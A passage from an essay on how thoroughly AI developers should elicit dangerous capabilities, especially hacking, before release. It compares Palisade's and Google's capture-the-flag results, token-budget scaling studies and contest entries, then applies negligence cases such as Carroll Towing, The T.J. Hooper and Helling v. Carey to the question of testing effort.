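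Both teams dropped challenges that nobody could solve in the test environment, such as those that depended on vanished websites, but their task sets are similar rather than identical. Turtayev and colleagues list seven tasks that they kept and Google left out. That would give Google 78 tasks, not 81, so the list or one of the totals must be slightly wrong. A few tasks either way can't explain a difference this large.

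Palisade's agent used ReAct, with GPT-4o producing both the reasoning and the commands. It had up to 30 turns, and shortly before the twelfth, a stronger model, o1-preview, wrote a plan based on what had happened so far. The agent ran on a version of Linux made for security testing, with added software, including a common tool for breaking weak encryption. It had up to five attempts at each challenge, starting over each time.

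None of this required a research breakthrough. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, say the work took five weeks. But three important parts did not exist in March 2024. The earliest version of GPT-4o dates from May, structured output from August, and o1-preview from September.

### Taking out the later parts

Turtayev and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that change one part of a system at a time to see how much the result depends on it. The last column of the table gives an assessment of whether Google could have used each part in March 2024.

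| Change to Palisade's agent | Solved, of 85 | Could Google have used the original part? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | Not as a whole |
| GPT-4o mini in place of GPT-4o | 71 | No |
| Simpler command format in place of structured output | 73 | Not OpenAI's feature, but probably an equivalent |
| GPT-4o in place of o1-preview for planning | 79 | No |
| No planning | 78 | Yes, with a model of the time |
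| 10 turns in place of 30 | 77 | Yes |
| No extra software | 78 | Yes |
| 10 seconds per command in place of 5 minutes | 78 | Yes |

Without structured output, the agent still solved 73 challenges. Removing o1-preview as well wouldn't necessarily lower the total by another two, to 71, because the two losses may overlap or interact. If the two challenges lost without o1-preview are among the eight lost without structured output, an agent without either could still solve 73. The result could also be well below 71. If a challenge needs either a clear plan or perfectly formatted commands, the agent solves it when one is missing but fails when both are, so the challenge doesn't appear in either loss.

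The planning rows have a similar problem. Removing planning altogether loses three tasks, which presumably include most of the two tasks lost when a weaker model does the planning. Adding the two losses would count the same benefit twice.

Allowing five attempts per challenge also hides some of the effect of removing a tool, because one lucky attempt can make up for its absence. The losses would probably have been larger with a single attempt. However, a difference of two or three tasks could easily be chance. Only a run with all the later parts removed together, using a model from before March 2024, would show what the remaining agent could do.

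All the ablations used GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini. They show that the later features were not essential for those models, but they do not show how well the older techniques would have worked on an older model.

### GPT-4 with ten attempts

Palisade's closest result to a date-restricted re-run uses the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Turtayev and colleagues gave it the simple agent that came with InterCode, with ten turns per attempt. It solved 40 of the 85 tasks with one attempt at each and 53 with ten attempts. The model, the agent and the idea of trying again were all public well before March 2024, so a tester could have achieved this 15-percentage-point rise at the time.

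The 53 is probably a low estimate of what the methods of March 2024 could have got from GPT-4, because it leaves out longer runs, planning and extra software. GPT-4o solved 26 with the same simple agent in one attempt, 43 in ten attempts, and 79 when it used the full agent and made its own plans. Because all three results come from one team using one set of tasks, they are much better evidence of the effect of elicitation than the comparison with Gemini, although the full agent relied on structured output.

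### Whether the models had seen the answers

The picoCTF challenges are old and popular, and players publish their solutions. A model trained on these solutions might produce a flag from memory. Turtayev and colleagues began to suspect this when an agent using GPT-3.5 Turbo got stuck on some tasks and submitted flags from other tasks.

They tested this by asking the agent to submit flags without solving the challenges. It got nine right. Seven took only one or two turns, so they may have been easy enough to answer at a glance, but the other two took longer. Even if all nine are among the 81 that the full agent solved, leaving them out gives 72 of 76, which is still 95%. The experiment could only detect flags the model could recite, so it would miss cases where the model had memorized someone else's solution but not the flag itself.

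Turtayev and colleagues concluded that the training data probably included part of the benchmark, and that this might explain why GPT models started out ahead of Gemini. They still think the gains from their agent are genuine.

Contamination might explain part of GPT-4's rise from 40 to 53, because ten attempts give a model ten chances to reproduce a memorized solution. If Gemini had not been trained on the same solutions, more attempts would have helped it less. Contamination also distorts the ablations. A model that has memorized an answer doesn't need a plan or extra software to give it, so the parts of the agent look less important than they would be on new challenges.

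### What Gemini 1.0 would have scored

No one appears to have published a test of Palisade's techniques on Gemini 1.0. If ten attempts had raised its score by 15 percentage points, as they did for GPT-4, it would have solved about 36 of the 81 tasks instead of 24. With GPT-4o's 20-point rise, it would have solved about 40. But if Google had allowed several attempts per task, the 24 would already include some of this gain.

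There was also reason at the time to doubt that the techniques would suit Google's models. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) tested two versions of PaLM 2, Gemini's predecessor, on database queries. Ten turns with feedback raised GPT-4's success rate from 9.1% to 73.7%, but PaLM 2's only from 11.5% to 12.9% in one version and from 7.9% to 9.9% in the other. Google could not assume that feedback would help Gemini, a newer and stronger model, as little as it had helped PaLM 2, or as much as it had helped GPT-4.

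Evidence on ReAct was also mixed, since it had helped GPT-3.5 Turbo with database queries but hurt it on command-line tasks. Part of that loss may come from how the experiment ended each run. The simpler method continued until the model succeeded or reached ten turns, while ReAct let the model decide when it was finished, so it could stop too early. A hacking agent that learns whether its flag is correct would be less prone to this problem. Turtayev and colleagues later found that ReAct was their most important improvement, but in March 2024 a careful reader could only have known that it was worth trying.

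*Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports a marked increase in hacking ability from Gemini 1.5 Pro to 2.5 Pro, so a high score from a newer Gemini would mostly reflect a better model. Google could answer the question by retesting Gemini 1.0, if it still has the weights. Until it does, the 57-task difference between 24 and 81 can't be used to measure what Google missed, which might be many tasks or only a handful.

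### How much work a strong agent takes

In March 2025, Palisade and the training company Hack The Box ran a contest called AI vs. Humans, in which AI agents competed against about 400 human teams on 20 hacking challenges over 48 hours. Petrov and Volkov report the effort that went into some of the entries.

| Entry | Work on the agent | AI vs. Humans | Cyber Apocalypse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | About 500 developer-hours | 19 of 20 | 20 of 62 |
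| Imperturbable | 17 developer-hours | 19 of 20 | Did not enter |
| Claude Code, run by Palisade | Ready-made program with a prompt for these challenges | 19 of 20 | 5 of 62 |
| Palisade's InterCode agent | Reused from 2024 | 14 of 20 | 2 of 62 |

A fourth agent also solved 19. Given these results, a developer that tested a model without any agent could not easily argue that building one was too much work. The prize pool was only $7,500, but that excludes the contestants' labour. At an assumed $100 an hour, CAI's work alone would cost $50,000 and Imperturbable's $1,700.

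Seventeen hours was also enough only because other people had already done most of the work. Imperturbable used Claude Code and a modified version of EnIGMA, a hacking agent published in September 2024. Imperturbable's creator mainly adjusted the prompts, for instance to stop the model from guessing flags and to make it inspect each challenge before choosing a strategy. Seventeen hours is the right measure of effort for a test in March 2025, because a developer could have started from the same programs. It is a poor guide to the effort needed in March 2024, when neither program was public.

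The tie at 19 may hide differences in ability, since an agent that could have solved much harder challenges had no way to show it. The organisers kept the contest simple by using only cryptography and reverse engineering challenges, which an agent can work on without contacting other machines.

A week later, some of the same agents entered Cyber Apocalypse, a larger contest with 62 challenges and over 8,000 registered human teams. CAI solved 20 challenges and Claude Code only 5. Petrov and Volkov explain that Palisade's set-up was not designed to connect to external machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. That left roughly 21 challenges Claude Code could attempt, so the missing connection explains much, but not all, of its low score. The remaining challenges were presumably also harder.

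The 500 hours may therefore have produced a benefit that the first contest could not measure. But the contests don't show how long Palisade would have needed to add a network connection. If a day's work would have raised the score from 5 to 15, the low score would be a good example of under-elicitation with an otherwise excellent tool. A developer that chooses a ready-made agent should at least check that it can perform every type of action the test requires.

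Palisade's own InterCode agent shows that success on one set of challenges may not carry over to others. It had solved 95% of one set, and within four months it solved 70% of another and 3% of a third.

Outside help isn't always available, either. Palisade invited nine start-ups that build hacking agents to the first contest, and none accepted, although another start-up entered uninvited. A developer that offers a prize for better elicitation may get an excellent result or no entries.

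In another experiment from 2025, Wei and colleagues took an open-weight model that solved 58% of 36 InterCode challenges in a single attempt, and tried to raise its success rate using eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, which cost less than $36. The best method had the model rewrite its own instructions after each failed attempt, and raised the success rate to at least 81%. Fine-tuning the model on 33 of its own successful runs also helped, and the developer of a closed model can do this even though outsiders normally can't.

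Retrying works only when the attacker can start again from the same position. Someone trying to crack a file at home can keep trying indefinitely, while a login page may lock the account after a few failures. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend assessing the two situations separately. A developer could reasonably discount a result that took a thousand attempts if the attack it worries about allows only one.

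### What larger token budgets change

Since late 2025, the simplest way to get better performance from a model has often been to let it work for longer. This requires little new code, so a developer that knows about it will have few practical excuses, other than cost, for not doing it.

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests with the security company Irregular in which models could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An agent using budgets this large has to summarise its earlier work periodically, because the full record would not fit in the model's working memory. AISI says that a larger budget had rarely changed results for older models, which tended to get stuck, but that models released since November 2025 could make good use of 10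 to 50 times more tokens than testers usually allowed.

A developer that stopped at 2 million tokens in the summer of 2025 therefore had a better excuse than one that did so a year later, when the finding was public and newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

A larger token budget can improve a model's results enough to change a conclusion about risk. AISI estimates the length of hacking task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, this length rose from about 2 hours to about 14 for the best models when the budget increased from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. With less than 30 million tokens, no model could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. In AISI's earlier tests of the same attack, models were still making progress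 at 100 million tokens.

Giving a model more tokens doesn't always improve its results. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares the token budgets that testers typically use with much larger ones. The table gives the average gain for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026.

| Test | Typical budget (upper end) | Larger budget | Gain in points |
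|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two programming tests were small partly because the usual budgets were already generous. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, yet increasing it more than 600-fold produced almost no gain. The FrontierMath figure is less certain than it looks because it comes from only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models. All ten models that AISI tested on its 71 short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

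Feedback probably explains part of the pattern. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when it wasn't. A hacker usually knows at once whether an attack has worked, but someone following a model's instructions for growing a virus may not know for weeks. The hacking results are therefore weak evidence that a larger budget would raise a score on a biology test.

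The same is true within cybersecurity. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that spending more raised success on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, but made no meaningful difference on a test of defensive work. On that test, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest and cost less than some of the other models.

How a tester divides the budget also affects the results. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 tokens to 100 million. They improved throughout, but the gains eventually shrank, and past a certain point starting a new attempt helped more than continuing the old one. A developer that spends its whole budget on one very long run may therefore miss successes that several shorter runs would have produced at the same cost.

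A low token budget can still be sensible for some purposes. AISI caps one series of its tests at 2.5 million tokens because the newest models would otherwise solve too much of the test for it to measure their ability, and because using the same cap makes models comparable over time. It acknowledges that the cap understates what the models can do. A developer could use such a test to track progress, but not to claim that its model falls below a danger threshold.

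### When a budget stops being affordable

AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60. Five runs of each of its 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 at the average price. Any company that trains leading models could afford that, though it might be a significant expense for a university group.

The cost rises steeply after that. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model might solve 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which is about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, reaching 60% would take about 2.4 billion tokens per run. If the price rose in proportion, the same set of tests would cost almost $170,000. The actual cost would probably be higher, since the gains tend to shrink at high budgets.

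The cost of a technique must also be calculated at prices from the testing date. In August 2024, OpenAI charged $2.50 per million input tokens for its newest version of GPT-4o and $5 for the May version. At those rates, a run that read 50 million tokens would have cost $125 or $250, plus the charge for output. A developer running its own model doesn't pay the retail price, but its computing was also more expensive then. Someone who repeats the test cheaply in 2026 may easily overlook this.

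Irregular proposes a measure that could help testers decide where to stop. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that a model may have an ability but show it only some of the time, so that the real barrier for an attacker is the cost of running it often enough. The measure is

cost per success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes.

When each run has a very small token budget, few runs succeed, and many tokens are used per success. As the budget grows, the number of tokens used per success falls, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. Suppose a developer makes 100 runs at each of three budgets.

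| Tokens per run | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $300 | 10 | $30 |
| 50 million | $1,000 | 40 | $25 |
| 200 million | $3,000 | 50 | $60 |

The cost per success is lowest at 50 million, and AISI suggests looking for this low point to avoid overspending. I think that is often too early to stop a safety test. Going on to 200 million brings ten more successes for another $2,000, or $200 each. A criminal who attacks thousands of small businesses, the sort of attacker Irregular has in mind, might not pay that, but someone who wants to break into one bank would.

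A better sign of a large enough budget is that increasing it no longer helps the model solve new tasks. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" on this basis. On the hardest hacking tasks, the best models were still solving new tasks at the largest budgets AISI tried, so a developer may have to stop while the score is still rising. It should then report the whole curve of score against budget, and the budget at which it stopped, so that nobody mistakes the last score for the model's limit.

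## How much effort a reasonable developer owes

A developer could test a model for years, because there is always another prompt to try or tool to add. It has to stop at some point, and it will leave out some techniques that it knew about and could have used. Leaving them out is careless only if they were worth the effort, and negligence law has a formula for deciding whether they were.

### The *Carroll Towing* formula

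In January 1944, six barges broke loose from a pier in New York harbour. One of them, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker. The tanker's propeller made a hole near the bottom of the barge, which sank with its cargo of flour. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, who was supposed to look after it, had gone ashore the previous afternoon.

Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame because of the bargee's absence. His answer, in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), was that an owner's duty depends on the probability P that the barge will break away, the size L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who fails to take a precaution is liable if

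B < P × L.

Hand put no numbers into his formula. He reasoned that crews in the wartime harbour were constantly moving barges, often in haste, so the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. He left open whether the same was true at night, when harbour custom might decide the matter.

The formula needs some adapting before it fits elicitation, because testing prevents harm only indirectly. The extra testing has to reveal an ability that the earlier tests missed, and the developer has to respond with safeguards that stop an attack. The expected benefit is therefore

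q × r × L,

where q is the chance that the extra testing reveals a missed ability, r is the chance that this ability would otherwise lead to harm that safeguards could have prevented, and L is the cost of that harm.

### One more week of testing

Suppose a developer has tested a model for a month and is considering another week of elicitation, which would cost $200,000 in salaries, computing and delay. The developer could spend the week testing whether the model can hack or whether it can write fake product reviews that get past a shop's filter.

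| | Hacking | Fake reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the week (B) | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Chance of revealing a missed ability (q) | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that the missed ability leads to preventable harm (r) | 10% | 50% |
| Cost of the harm (L) | $100 million | $1 million |
| Expected harm avoided | $500,000 | $25,000 |

The developer owes the extra week for the hacking test but not for the fake reviews, even though harm from fake reviews is five times as likely as harm from hacking.

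Each week needs its own calculation, because later weeks usually find less. If q falls from 5% in the first extra week of hacking tests to 3% in the second and 1% in the third, the weeks are worth $500,000, $300,000 and $100,000. The developer should stop after two, because the third week would cost $200,000, twice what it is worth. That remains true even if a claimant points out that all three weeks together would have avoided $900,000 of expected harm for $600,000.

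How to measure the developer's burden is also open to argument. A scaffold built during the extra week will probably be useful for testing the next model too, so counting all the work of building it against this test exaggerates the burden. Delay adds to the burden if it keeps a useful tool from hospitals or security teams. It is less clear that a court should count sales the developer loses to a competitor, since the competitor gains most of what the developer loses.

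A developer can sometimes avoid the extra testing by assuming that its model has the dangerous capability. If the safeguards against hacking would cost only $50,000, the developer could add them without finding out whether the model needs them.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

The weak point of the calculation is that q and r are guesses. An honest developer might put q between 1% and 10% and r between 1% and 20%. The extra week of hacking tests is then worth anything from $10,000 to $2 million, and each side in a lawsuit could find an expert to support its preferred end of the range.

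It can help to calculate how high the probability must be to justify the cost. If the week costs $200,000 and could prevent a $100 million loss, it is worthwhile when q × r is more than 1 in 500. People who can't agree on an exact probability may still agree on whether it is above 1 in 500.

Weighing the cost of testing against the expected harm it prevents stops working when the possible harm is enormous. For a pandemic costing $1 trillion, a $200,000 week of testing breaks even if it has a 1 in 5 million chance of preventing the pandemic. The week is worth $1 million if that chance is 1 in a million but only $10,000 if it is 1 in 100 million, and nobody can tell which is closer to the truth. A court that applied the formula literally could demand almost any amount of testing, and the only practical limit would be evidence that more testing had stopped finding anything.

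Some courts raise the standard of care for very dangerous things. Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty* includes *Wood v. Groh* (2000), in which a 15-year-old used a screwdriver to open his father's locked gun cabinet and later accidentally shot a girl. The Kansas Supreme Court held that the parents owed the highest degree of care in keeping the gun, not just reasonable care. A court might require the same care for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but the developer would still not know how many weeks to spend on testing.

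The same collection includes *McCarty v. Pheasant Run* (1987), in which a hotel guest sued after an intruder attacked her. She argued that the hotel should have had better locks, more guards or a walkway inaccessible from the ground. The appeals court endorsed Hand's formula but admitted that juries rarely get the numbers it requires and have to make rough judgments. McCarty lost, partly because she had not shown what her precautions would have cost or whether they would have worked. Someone who lists ten techniques an AI developer could have tried would have the same problem without evidence of what each would have cost and revealed.

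### Radios on tugboats

Courts often start with what other companies did, because that is much easier to prove than a probability. The leading American case on common practice is *The T.J. Hooper*. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges north from Virginia when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios and had missed the weather reports.

Many tugs already carried radios at the time of *The T.J. Hooper*, according to the trial judge's ruling (Coxe, 1931). A captain who testified for the tugs' owner said that 90% of the tugs on that coast had one, although many of the sets belonged to the captains themselves. Four other tugs had set out with similar tows on the same afternoon, and all took shelter before the storm. Three of their captains testified, and Coxe found that they had gone in because of the radio reports. He concluded that using a radio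 was almost universal and that owners therefore had a duty to supply one that worked.

The appeals court agreed with the result but not with all of the reasoning. In *The T.J. Hooper*, as reproduced by Whitney, Hand found no general custom of equipping tugs with radios, because only one company supplied them to its crews. He held the owner liable anyway, reasoning that a suitable set cost little, was reasonably reliable and gave the barges a great deal of protection, and that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting such a device. Where some companies thought a device necessary and others did not, he was willing to say that the first group was right.

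The captains' private radios have a close parallel in AI companies. Programmers may use a coding agent every day while the safety team tests the same model with a bare prompt. Even if no company has officially adopted agents for safety testing, this everyday use shows that agents are cheap and effective.

Hand's willingness to side with the early adopters suits elicitation less well. The value of a weather forecast to a tug captain was obvious, but in early 2024 it was much less obvious whether ReAct would help with a hacking test, given its mixed results on other tasks. One company's decision to use a technique shows that it was available, but other companies may have had good reasons to doubt that it would help.

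### An eye test and a breathing monitor

In *Helling v. Carey*, the Washington Supreme Court went further and overruled a whole profession's settled practice. Barbara Helling had been seeing two eye doctors since 1959. They first measured her eye pressure in October 1968, when she was 32, and found glaucoma, which had already destroyed most of her field of vision. One of the doctors thought she had probably had the disease for ten years or more.

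In *Helling v. Carey*, Hunter (1974) held that eye doctors were negligent for not testing a patient under 40 for glaucoma, even though both sides' experts agreed that doctors did not routinely test patients that young. Only about 1 in 25,000 of them had the disease. The test was simple, harmless and relatively cheap, it would have detected the disease, and doctors already gave it to older patients, so it was clearly available.

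The court did not work out whether the test was worth its cost. It said only that the one young patient in 25,000 with glaucoma deserved the same protection as everyone else. If each test cost $4, finding that one case would cost $100,000, which might well be worth paying to save someone's sight but was a lot of money in 1968. Among patients over 40, 2% to 3% of whom had glaucoma, finding a case would cost at most $200.

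A developer can test for rare problems more easily than the eye doctors could, because one evaluation covers every copy of the model. However, few elicitation techniques are as dependable as their eye pressure test. Giving a model a command line when testing its hacking ability probably comes close. A court would have less reason to reject an industry-wide practice of testing without a complicated agent that might not have worked.

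*Washington v. Washington Hospital Center* arose while medical practice was changing. LaVerne Thompson, a healthy 36-year-old, had surgery under general anaesthetic in November 1987. According to her lawyers, the nurse put the breathing tube into her oesophagus instead of her windpipe, and nobody noticed until lack of oxygen had caused catastrophic brain damage. They argued that the hospital should have supplied a capnograph, which measures the carbon dioxide a patient breathes out and would have shown the problem in time.

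No rule required capnographs. Farrell (1990), in *Washington v. Washington Hosp. Center*, considered whether a jury could still find that a reasonably prudent hospital of that type would have supplied one, and upheld the verdict of about $4.6 million. The evidence of availability came from several directions:

- Thompson's expert said that his own hospital had the monitors, and Cass (1991), in *From the Literature*, reports that he knew of four other major hospitals that did.
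- The Harvard teaching hospitals had published standards in August 1986 that called the monitoring "an emerging standard" and strongly preferred it. The national society of anaesthetists encouraged it two months later.
- The hospital's own expert conceded that many hospitals were converting to the monitors by 1987, according to CaseBriefsCo's *Washington v. Washington Hospital Center*.
- The head of the hospital's anaesthesia department had asked for the monitors around the end of 1986 and wanted them working by July. His request warned that without them the hospital would fail to meet the national standard of care.

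The last item would worry a lawyer most. At the trial, the head of department said there was no standard for monitoring equipment in November 1987, but he had said the opposite in his own request. An AI company's files could easily contain something similar, such as a message from the evaluation team asking for a larger token budget because the current one makes the results meaningless. If managers refused, they would need a better reason than the small budgets at other companies.

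The Washington court only allowed a jury to find the hospital negligent, whereas the court in *Helling* decided the question itself instead of leaving it to the jury. Most disputes about elicitation would probably be closer to the hospital case, with respectable experts on both sides and a practice that only some companies had adopted.

### The English rule on professional opinion

English law gives professional practice more weight. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient suffered fractures when doctors gave him electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant. Doctors disagreed about whether to use relaxants. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what he did as proper, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital, and English courts have since applied the rule to other professions.

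Under *Bolam*, Hand could not have chosen between the tug companies simply by saying that those with radios were right. A developer that tested a model with a single prompt might win if a few respected evaluators testified that they did the same.

The House of Lords limited the rule in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a case about a two-year-old who suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to attend to his breathing difficulties. Expert opinion protects a defendant only if it has a logical basis, meaning the experts weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. The Lords expected judges to reject a genuine expert's view only rarely.

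*Bolitho* would make some of the usual reasons for light testing hard to defend. An evaluator might choose a bare prompt because it allows a fair comparison with last year's models, which is a logical way to track progress but not to rule out danger. Stopping at 10 million tokens because the score had been flat since 2 million would be much easier to defend.

It is also unclear whether AI evaluation has a responsible body of opinion, as medicine does. Doctors share long training and professional rules. Many of the people who know most about testing leading models work for the few companies that build them, and those companies save money when the accepted standard is low. A court might reasonably defer less to these evaluators' shared practice than to that of doctors.

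### What a slow field does to common practice

Published research may be an even worse guide to what a developer should do. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. It compared the strongest model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150.

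The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year. In the first quarter of 2026, the most common model in the papers was still GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024.

The size of the gap depends heavily on an assumption about dates. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could read gave the date of the tests. For the rest, they assumed a test date 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report their test dates may be more careful in other ways too, so the true figure for the whole field could well lie between 3.52 points and the estimate for all the papers.

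The gap measures how old or weak the models were, not how poorly they were elicited. The study can show only what authors reported about elicitation. Of the papers on models that could reason before answering, 21.2% stated in the full text whether reasoning was switched on. Of the papers on models that could use tools, 5.6% stated whether the model had access to them. About 1 paper in 85 gave every setting that applied. Some authors surely used good methods without describing them, but nobody can establish common practice from papers that don't describe their methods.

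Small omissions can also add up. Gringras and Salahshoor give an example in which each of nine weaknesses in a test cuts a model's measured performance by 10%. If the weaknesses are independent, only 39% is left. They also trace a coding score from 80.8% down to 9.9% through nine such steps, but this is only an illustration, because six steps are estimates and several involve switching to a weaker model. If a test is judged one technique at a time, a developer might be able to defend each omission as normal even though the test as a whole missed most of what the model could do.

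If courts took common practice from this literature, the standard would fall further behind the best models every year. Most of these papers are by academics with limited budgets who have to wait for journals, whereas a developer has its newest model before anyone else and can test it the same day. Other large developers and government testers are a more relevant comparison. The repeated attempts that OpenAI and Anthropic allowed in their own hacking tests are better evidence of what a large company can do than academic papers on GPT-4o.

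Common practice still matters because developers need some warning of what the law expects. Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in 1881, in lectures reprinted by Open Casebook, that people must be able to know a legal standard in advance. Treating the practice of leading developers as a floor makes sense. A company that does less than its competitors needs a good explanation, but one that does the same could still be careless if they all ignore an obvious, inexpensive technique.

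### Judging with hindsight

People who ask whether a developer should have tried a technique usually already know that it worked. In a case about two patients paralysed by contaminated anaesthetic, Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at "the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles", which is good advice that people find very hard to follow.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested this with a story about a city that could reduce the risk of a flood by paying people to look after a bridge through the winter. One group decided in advance whether the city should take the precaution. The others learned that the flood had happened and decided whether the city had been negligent. All of them saw a slide show with the same expert testimony (Stetson University, *When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past*, 2023), presented as a public hearing to the first group and as a trial to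 the others. One version of the trial ended with a judge warning that it is difficult to estimate a risk after the event.

Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* reports that 24% of the people who decided in advance thought the city should pay for the precaution, compared with 56.9% of those who knew about the flood. The judge's warning made no significant difference. People who knew about the flood also estimated that it had been more likely, so they were using a larger P in Hand's formula.

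A different warning to jurors might work better, and Conklin (2022) reports promising results from one in *I Knew It All Along*. But hindsight bias seems strong enough that hiding the outcome from the people making the judgment would be safer.

In an elicitation dispute, a court or regulator could fairly easily test whether a technique was an obvious choice at the time. It could give independent evaluators the developer's records as they stood on the testing date, the papers then available and a fixed budget, and ask which techniques they would try next, without telling them which one later raised the score. If eight out of ten chose that technique, the developer would have trouble calling it obscure. If nobody did, the claim that it was obvious would look like hindsight. The evaluators would have to be people who didn't already know the result, and they might be hard to find for a famous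 model.

The outcome is somewhat relevant. If a simple technique doubled the score within an hour, that is some evidence that a trial in March would have taken little effort and been informative. It is weaker evidence of what the developer should have expected, because nobody hears about the other techniques that people tried for an hour without success.

### Matching the effort of attackers

The effort required could also depend on who might misuse the model. Redwood Research suggests comparing the labour and skill of the developer's red team with those of the attackers it represents. In its example, a hundred full-time contractors would probably outnumber and outclass the terrorists who might act alone. The contractors would not outclass everyone who experiments with models, and lone attackers can use what those people publish, so the red team has to keep reading it too.

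The comparison has to include the total effort of all the attackers, because only one of them needs to succeed. Ten testers working for four weeks put in about 1,600 hours, while 5,000 amateur hackers spending ten hours each on the model put in 50,000. Most of the hackers will try the same things, so the red team doesn't need to match their total hours, but a few weeks of work by a small team is less effort than it sounds.

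A government's hackers may be better than any team a company can assemble, so the developer can't reasonably owe a test as thorough as theirs. They also need the model less, since they can do much of the work themselves, which reduces the harm that better testing could prevent. But the developer can admit the mismatch and set its safeguards as if the model were somewhat more capable than its test score suggests.

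A developer also owes more testing before it publishes a model's weights than before it releases a hosted model. If testing misses an ability, the developer can add safeguards to a hosted model later, but these won't protect copies of published weights. The missed ability is therefore more likely to cause harm if the weights are published.

### Whether small developers owe less

In negligence law, a small company's argument that it can't afford the tests a company like Google runs generally carries little weight. Holmes pointed out that a man born hasty and awkward has to meet the same standard as his neighbours, because his accidents hurt them as much as deliberate carelessness would. Likewise, a start-up with no security experts can't use its inexperience to excuse a poor hacking test.

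Holmes made an exception for a clear incapacity, such as blindness. The law doesn't require a blind man to see, but he must take his blindness into account when deciding what to do. By analogy, a firm that rents a model through an API can't be at fault for failing to fine-tune weights it has never had. But if the firm can't test for a serious danger at all, it should hire someone who can or leave the dangerous feature out.

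A small developer can still owe less, because the formula depends on risk. A weak model with 200 business customers creates fewer chances of harm than a leading model with a billion users, so an extra week of testing is worth less. This argument fails if the small company releases a powerful model for anyone to download. Limited resources are also a weaker excuse than they used to be. In the 2025 hacking contest, one entrant needed only 17 hours to adapt existing programs into an agent that tied for the top score among AI entries.

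Many small firms only modify a larger company's model, and they can reasonably rely on the original tests for abilities their changes are unlikely to affect. For example, a firm that trains the model further on security exercises should repeat the hacking tests, but would seldom need to repeat the biology tests.

### Strict liability as an alternative

These difficulties would matter less under strict liability, where careful testing is no defence. Kahn reported in 2026 that strict liability is gaining support as a way of regulating AI companies. *Operational Agency* takes the opposing approach of keeping negligence and demanding more skill from developers.

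Justice Utter argued for strict liability in *Helling*. He agreed that Barbara Helling should win but thought it illogical to call the doctors careless when they had taken all the precautions their profession prescribed. He would have made them pay because they could have prevented the harm with a simple test and she could not. He added that juries struggle to judge technical standards of care, and that doctors can spread the cost through insurance.

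The argument is stronger for AI in one respect, because a court deciding negligence has to guess q and r years later with limited information, while a developer under strict liability estimates them before release using everything it knows. A developer that expects to pay for a $100 million attack has a reason to buy the extra week of testing whenever that week would reduce its expected liability by more than $200,000. It also has a reason to look for techniques that nobody has published, and nobody has to prove afterwards what a reasonable company would have done.

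Holmes gave the traditional reply that people have to act, that the public generally benefits when they do, and that making them pay for accidents no prudent person could have foreseen turns the law into a clumsy form of insurance. A developer liable for every misuse might hold back models that would do far more good than harm, because it would pay for the harm but collect only part of the benefit.

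The largest harms exceed what any company can pay. A developer with $500 million in assets can't lose more than that, whether its model causes $1 billion of damage or $1 trillion. When deciding how much to test, it would therefore ignore 99.95% of the cost of the larger disaster, and it would test too little. Compulsory insurance could help, but insurers can pay only a limited amount too. For catastrophic risks, regulators would still need to decide how much testing is enough before release.

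Even under strict liability, courts would still face some disputes about elicitation. In European countries that keep the development-risk defence, the parties would argue over which techniques were accessible, although after C-300/95 a developer could not defend itself by showing that it followed the industry's usual practice.

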